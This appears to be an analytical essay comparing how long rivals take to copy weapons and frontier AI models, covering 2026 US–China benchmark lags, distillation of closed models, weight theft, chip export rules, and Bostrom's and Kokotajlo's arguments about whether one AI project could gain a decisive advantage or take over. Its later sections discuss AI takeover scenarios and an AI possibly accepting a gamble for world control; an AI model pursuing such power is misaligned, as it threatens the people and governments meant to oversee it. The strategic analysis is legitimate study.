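Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic study of imitation costs in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the figures for the other 14. The study measured build time, from when the imitator began its research to when it put its product on sale.

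On average, imitators took 70 percent as long as the innovator and spent 65 percent as much, but both figures varied widely. In about half the cases, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator did. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not reveal. Patents were a modest obstacle, and competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

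These figures help explain why lags in complex weapons can grow even if copying becomes no harder relative to inventing. If the leader takes *T* years and the rival needs a fraction *r* of that time, then

replication lag = start delay + *r* × *T*

If a rival starts when the leader succeeds and takes 0.7 times as long (*r* = 0.7), it will lag by about two years on a product that took the leader three years, and by 14 years on a fighter that took 20. Gilli and Gilli note that the time needed to develop a weapon has grown from a few months to years or even decades, so the same ratio will produce much longer lags than it did in 1906.

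Agarwal and Gort found that the time before competitors entered a new civilian market shrank over the twentieth century. Knowledge also began crossing borders faster. According to Mansfield, 27 percent of the technologies that American companies passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries in 1960–68 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent in 1969–78. Civilian engineers can change employers, and equipment makers sell the same machines to competing firms, but governments restrict both when the product is a weapon.

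Weapons makers used to benefit more from civilian progress. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year. Carmakers today have little experience with stealth coatings or single-crystal turbine blades, so a country with excellent civilian industry may still have to learn to make them from the beginning.

Some of the contrast comes from what researchers count. They count a company as entering a market as soon as it sells a competing product, even a poor one, but judge the J-20 by whether it equals the F-22. The number of rivals also matters, since a new consumer product may attract dozens of competitors, while very few countries are trying to build a stealth fighter.

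Civilian technology can also be very slow to copy if it is complex enough. ASML's commercial EUV chipmaking machines still have no competitor.

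## How far rivals trail in frontier AI

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones on the broadest independent tests. On tests that Chinese developers chose themselves, the gap was two months or less. The leading American companies usually matched one another within weeks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. A model rarely remains one for more than a few months, so researchers measure a separate lag for each level of capability.

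### Reading a lag from test scores

Researchers run many models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They combine each model's results into one score and plot the scores against release dates. A rival's lag is the time since the leader first reached the rival's current score.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 scored 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. That put K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the American frontier had passed K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Fitting a smooth line through each country's best scores gave a lag of 6.1 months. This method is less sensitive to the release dates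 of individual models, but it can hide a sudden change of pace.

The combined score usually comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In the simplest version, a model of capability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ, and

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. This lets researchers compare models that took partly different tests, though the scores still depend on the choice of tests.

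This method gives the replication lag for the level K3 had reached. Rivals had not yet matched the best American model of the day, so that lag could only be forecast. scaling01 forecast it for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and estimated that the model would score about 161. Moonshot needed another 5.5 points and had been gaining about 14 a year. On that trend, it would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave a lag of 11 months. Both forecasts are longer than K3's lag because Mythos Preview was a large jump and Anthropic was improving faster than Moonshot.

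Release dates also understate the lead. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies could add another month. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so outsiders cannot tell how much release dates understate the lead.

### One model, several lags

The choice of tests can change the measured lag much more than the choice of method. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) found that on DeepSeek's own published results, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it performed more like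 GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. On three sets of mathematics problems, V4 almost matched GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model, and both solved at least 96 percent. The gap was much larger on two unpublished tests. On PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

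Developers can train a model to do well on public tests, or the questions can leak into its training data. This probably explains some of the difference, but V4 also did badly on hacking challenges from a public platform, solving an estimated 32 percent against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. Hard tasks can reveal a larger gap between models, whether or not the tasks are secret.

CAISI's overall scores were 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 was level with V4, American models gained 460 points in a little over eight months, so the margin corresponds to about half a month of progress. The six-month difference between CAISI's tests and DeepSeek's is far larger than this margin, which covers chance variation within CAISI's tests.

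CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it is not a neutral party. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates". But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

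Estimates of the lag also varied for two other Chinese models released in 2026. One was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June and described as falling between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level overall with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and estimated the lag at 3.4 months.

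| Chinese model | Tests | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| | Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Z.ai's claim for coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Under 2 months |
| | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
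| | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| | ECI | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| | FrontierMath, hard mathematics | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

scaling01 points out that short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. Someone choosing a model for office work may reasonably care more about this index than about hard mathematics. For a government worried about cyberattacks, the hacking results matter more.

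Kimi K3's performance was unusually uneven. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it beat the best American models at designing web pages and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on general text in the rankings of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot had published, 24 were for vision or agent tasks and none were for hacking.

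The British and American governments tested K3's hacking a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to use a flaw to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

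Claims that the two countries are almost level usually compare scores rather than dates. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described near parity. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. A 3 percent gap can mean a lag of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. The gap also has to be small on any test that both countries' models have nearly mastered.

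### Whether China is catching up

Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. That average predates the Chinese releases of 2026.

Epoch AI reports that open-weight models from any country have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. It also puts the average difference in score at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so converting points into time at OpenAI's pace would give about twice the lag. Epoch AI's figure is useful for comparison with its own earlier estimate of three months. By that measure, the gap has grown slightly.

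Other measures show the lag shrinking. yaroslavvb found that open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The change in hacking ability was smaller. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

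The forecasts disagree in the same way. When scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they never did. A few years of releases are a weak basis for predicting who will lead next year. China has probably gained ground in common tasks such as coding, but there is less evidence that it has done so in the hardest tasks.

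### Gaps between American companies

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and Epoch AI's scores for them differ by less than a point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher two weeks later, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks after that. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro came within two points of Mythos Preview's estimated score 16 days after Anthropic announced that model. Differences this small are well within the index's margin of error, so it is hard to say who led in some of these months. But an American company can still fall behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind the Chinese companies by July.

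The companies have also reached some research results at almost the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The problem, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. On 5 December, the two companies said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

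Companies that publish on the same day may have made their discoveries weeks or months apart, because a company with a finished proof may hold it back for checking and then publish quickly when a competitor does. The companies announced their cryptography results jointly, so the date is even weaker evidence of who was first. They named no algorithms, so it is also unclear whether they found the same weaknesses. Still, both pairs of results show that neither company was the only one with models capable of this work for long.

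As with the ICBM and the jet, some of the closeness is expected because the rivals are well matched. But luck alone would produce an average gap of about 17 days only if completion times had a standard deviation of half a month. That is very little for projects this large, so companies are probably also timing their releases in response to each other. They also share much of their background. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers can change employers within the United States far more easily than a Soviet bomb designer could have moved to Los Alamos.

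### Papers, open weights and distillation

Chinese developers can learn from American work through published research and open-weight models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* calls Llama 2, released by the American company Meta in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Since then, China has taken the lead in open models. In CAISI's tests in late 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on seven of eight benchmarks. The best Chinese companies therefore have less to learn from American open-weight models, although they can still learn from one another's models.

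Distillation also gives Chinese developers access to closed American models. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents on the practice. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. Once o1 had solved a problem, the team could reuse its answer as often as it liked.

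Distillation has since spread from university experiments to industry. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Distillation is legal and common in many countries, but both American companies restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. When American officials complained in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

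Distillation is more useful to a rival than the wreck of a British radar was to German engineers, because the rival can put questions to a working model. But it has similar limits. The answers show what a good model produces but reveal little about how its maker trained it. The rival also needs chips to train its own model, and it can't start until the leader lets people use the original. A company that keeps its best model private prevents rivals from distilling that model.

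Distillation may also explain why some Chinese models are so uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could account for K3's weak hacking results. One possible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models, leaving fewer good answers to copy. The British and American testers tested the American models without those safeguards, so they saw abilities that a distiller could not.

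Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. The possible explanations scaling01 offered included the start of large-scale distillation, luck, and training aimed at well-known tests. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, which is roughly what happened to Soviet computer makers.

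### Staff, theft and chips

There is much less public evidence about staff moves and theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The case concerned the machines used to train models, not the models themselves. If a Chinese company had stolen an American model's trained parameters and released the model as its own, it would trail by only weeks. The measured lags are months, which suggests that this has not happened. Secret use cannot be ruled out, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason not to submit it for testing.

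Chips are a different kind of channel because they supply the means to train a model rather than knowledge of how to do it. China makes far fewer AI chips than it needs, so its companies have also rented advanced American ones in data centres abroad. Under a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power from such chips.

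### The delays of November 2026

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation and said the computing rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

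Moonshot had trouble with the safeguards too, and reportedly switched to copying Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot also trains its models on computers it rents abroad. If it loses access to them completely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun running its own data centre with Chinese chips.

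The computing rule is unlikely to have caused much of the delay that Reuters reported, because a model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect. The safeguards came earlier and are a more plausible cause. But GLM-5.5 could easily be late for ordinary engineering reasons, because it has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime. Reuters's sources were also anonymous, and people at a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame Washington or competitors.

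If the safeguards did slow Z.ai and Moonshot, then distillation had been saving them time, though the reports do not show how much. The delay would understate the total time saved by distillation, because only one source was blocked and Moonshot switched to Google and Meta. Moonshot's longer release interval is a forecast for a complete cut-off, which had not occurred.

A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if its new models were no further behind at release. If each model is five months behind when it appears and a new one comes out every six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. With one release a year, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. Other Chinese companies would release models in some of these gaps, so the effect on China as a whole would be smaller.

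Comparing the two companies over the next year should provide better evidence than either delay does alone. Both face the same safeguards, but Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres, so if the computing rule matters, Moonshot should fall further behind than Z.ai. Two companies make a very small sample, and they differ in many other ways. The comparison would also need to use private tests, because a company short of computing power may concentrate on doing well on public ones.

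In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. CAISI had already measured a lag of about eight months in the spring, before the new rule, and Epoch AI's record since 2023 includes a 14-month lag. A nine-month lag would therefore be within the previous range and would not by itself show that the American measures had worked.

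## What carries over to AI

A rival in AI needs chips, much as the Soviet Union needed uranium and reactors, and research ideas still leak. Unlike a stolen idea, a stolen copy of a trained AI model works as soon as the thief runs it. AI also improves so quickly that a lead of a few months could matter more than America's four-year lead in atomic bombs. People disagree about whether such a lead could let one project dominate the world.

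### Chips, ideas and trained weights

| What an AI developer needs | Closest historical case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Uranium mines and plutonium plants | A rival can rent them abroad |
| Algorithms | Published nuclear physics | Companies now keep their best ones secret |
| Trained weights | None | A copy works at once and costs almost nothing to make |
| Answers from a working model | The captured magnetron | Any customer can obtain them |
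| Skilled researchers | Jet-engine makers | AI can do part of their work |

Better algorithms have recently improved models more than extra computing power has. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal measurements of its models. Most Claude models released that year, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

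China has enough chips for a training run of that size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could finish one in about five weeks with its chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. But a rival also needs the algorithms that make such a small run sufficient, and finding them takes many experiments. Kaplan therefore still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, Anthropic spends about as much in a year as the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

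Some ideas take much less computation to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central step in language models, took about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. Good ideas can also make up for a shortage of chips. The final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best in large training runs.

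Many algorithms improve efficiency more in larger runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, one technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A rival with few chips would gain less from stealing such a technique, and might test it on a small model and wrongly conclude that it was useless.

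AI companies have also become more secretive, as nuclear physicists did around 1940. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers.

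No earlier case resembles the theft of an AI model's weights, the parameters it learns in training. The Soviet Union took about four years to build an atomic bomb after obtaining the design, but a thief would need only suitable chips and software to run a stolen model. The weights would not show how the developer had trained the model, so the thief might struggle to build its successor. But the stolen model could help with the research needed to build one, which a bomb design could not do.

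Start delays, which explain much of the lags for stealth aircraft and the French hydrogen bomb, matter less in AI because the main rivals are already making full-scale efforts. The remaining lag is mostly build time. A start delay could return if a company secretly found a much better method and its rivals kept working on the old one, as Soviet physicists did with the layer cake.

### Bostrom's argument

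Bostrom argues that whether one project can dominate depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from human-level to radically superhuman intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another post in Katja Grace's series on his book, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the leader finishes before its nearest rival starts. Past leads have mostly been months or years, so a fast takeoff would probably leave one project far ahead, while a slow one would leave several close together.

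With an eight-month lag, a Chinese project would begin its takeoff after a six-month American takeoff had already ended. If the American takeoff lasted two years, the two would overlap for 16 months. The leading American companies are usually only weeks apart, so one could finish its takeoff before the others started theirs only if a takeoff took weeks or less.

According to a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks a lead of a few months could be enough for the first strongly superintelligent system to stop its competitors and establish a singleton, his term for a single power with ultimate control.

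Critics doubt that the takeoff will be so short. Bostrom suggested that one missing insight might hold AI back until it suddenly jumped far past human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this implausible, partly because AI had made slow but steady progress for 60 years. Progress is no longer slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. But progress has still come in fairly small steps, so the critics may be right to doubt a sudden jump, even though they were wrong about speed.

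Rivals may also keep up because they benefit from the same progress. Grace points out that in Bostrom's model, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world until the AI itself contributes more. Until then, other projects should improve almost as fast.

A single company would also have to outgrow the rest of the world. A commenter on Grace's post quotes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano replies that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that others would probably seize a dominant firm's assets by force. AI companies now start from a much larger base. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing alone, so it would need only a 250-fold increase to reach the $10 trillion implied by that estimate.

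### Kokotajlo's answer

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts that progress will be gradual but still puts the chance that one project could dominate at 30 percent or more. He starts from Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argues that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. An eight-month lead would be enough if progress were at least 45 times faster.

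Kokotajlo argues that one project can get far ahead even while the rest of the world makes more discoveries, because each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and the second project makes 10, and both keep them secret. Everyone else makes 80 and publishes them. After a year the leader can use 92 discoveries, the second project 90, and the others 80. The leader makes less than an eighth of the discoveries but can use the most, and its lead grows every year.

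A lead of two discoveries in 92 would not let anyone take over the world. The argument is worrying only if discoveries speed up further discoveries, so that a small lead compounds. Kokotajlo expects this but leaves it out of his simple model.

Spies and leaks could also spread the leader's secrets. Kokotajlo doubts that they would become 10 to 100 times more common just because research had sped up. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is much harder to seal than one AI project. This argument is good for ideas that leak one at a time but weaker for model weights, because a single theft would give the rival the results of years of secret research.

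He also expected investors or governments to fund the leader while it kept its technology to itself. That was easier to imagine in 2019, when computing cost AI companies far less. Today, a company that sells nothing has to raise tens of billions of dollars a year. A company can instead sell access to a model while keeping the weights secret, but rivals can then distil the model.

Weaker projects might also join forces. Kokotajlo thinks this would be hard because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. But the combined projects would have plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

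### An eight-month lag when progress triples

When progress is steady,

capability gap = lag × leader's rate of progress

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2025, and Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is an average gain of a little under 2 points a month. At 2 points a month, a rival eight months behind the leader would trail by 16 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1.

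Now suppose the leader triples its pace to 6 points a month. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about the rival.

| What happens | Gap after 8 months | Gap after 12 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 16 points | 16 points | 8 months |
| Leader speeds up; lag stays at 8 months | 48 points | 48 points | 8 months |
| Leader speeds up; rival never does | 48 points | 64 points | 10.7 months |
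| Both speed up at once | 16 points | 16 points | 2.7 months |
| Leader speeds up; rival steals its weights in month 8 but keeps its old pace | 0 points | 16 points | 2.7 months |

If the leader triples its pace and the lag stays at eight months, the gap triples to 48 points, almost the difference between GPT-4o and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The rival also triples its pace, but eight months after the leader. Until then, its scores are the same as those of a rival that will never speed up, and the measured lag is eight months in both cases. Anyone who watched only the lag would not notice the leader pulling away. The lag can also make the rival seem to be catching up when it isn't. If both sides speed up at once, the lag falls to less than three months, although the rival is still 16 points behind.

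A rival that steals the leader's weights closes the gap completely, but if it keeps improving at its old pace, it is 16 points behind again four months later.

Whether a rival that stole the leader's model would stay that slow depends on what made the leader faster. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and thought AI was the main reason. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI may have had to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to produce that speedup. The thief would get much of the same help from the stolen model.

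It would not get Anthropic's computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI, compared with METR's 80 percent, because Anthropic probably also increased the computing power it used for research. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose a Chinese thief had the same AI labour as the leader but only a ninth of its research computing, in line with Parrack's estimate for the two countries. Its software would improve at about 37 percent of the leader's pace, or 2.2 points a month in the example, which is hardly faster than before the theft. The real figure could be lower, because the thief would also need chips to run the stolen model.

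### Was the nuclear monopoly decisive?

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. For most of that time it had very few. Its stockpile held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs, all in one group based in New Mexico. The stockpile reached about 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

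In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East.

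JoshuaFox, a reader of Grace's post, suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another reader, Lumifer, replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by taking the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's estimate supports Lumifer. It found that an atomic attack would kill 2.7 million people, about a tenth of Soviet losses in the Second World War. JoshuaFox's case is stronger for a long war, because by 1949 the United States was adding more than a hundred bombs a year.

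The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. The United States never made that threat, so history cannot settle the argument. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, though he may have thought the Americans had too few bombs or would not use them. Another reader, Larks, argues that a government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of world control and destruction, but that an AI might accept it.

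An AI leader would have less trouble deploying its technology in large numbers, because it can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. But if the model designed a new weapon, factories would still have to build it, and eight months is a short time for that. A lead in AI could turn into power much sooner through cyberattacks, which need no factories. Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world in the 1940s, a small group could hardly have done so. An AI company would similarly depend on a government for armed force, unless its AI could replace that support.

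### The case against calling it a race

Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, so the free world's survival is at stake in the race to build it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* objects that such arguments rely on several hidden premises, including that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that the rival is racing, and that the winner could control the AI it built.

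Even if all of this were true, racing could be a mistake, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain control of the world would have a strong reason to attack first. A country close to winning the race would therefore be in more danger the more decisive winning seemed.

Governments have also misjudged whom they were racing. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had decided not to attempt one during the war. The bombing of Hiroshima then prompted the Soviet crash programme. American fears of a missile gap with the Soviet Union also proved unfounded. But holding back does not always persuade a rival to hold back too. Andrei Sakharov later wrote that if the Americans had stopped work on the hydrogen bomb, Stalin's government would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness.

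To avoid a race, both sides would need an agreement they could verify, and most proposals for verification rely on monitoring large data centres. backslashN worries in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Kaplan's figures make such agreements much less useful, because a small training run is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov replies that the figures cover most of the Claude models released in 2026 but perhaps not the strongest. He guesses that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using the latest algorithms would still need about 10^26 to match it.

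A run of that size would occupy a data centre like Horinger for weeks, and Cottier and Bye studied Horinger from satellite images. But algorithms keep improving, so a hidden project will need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability.
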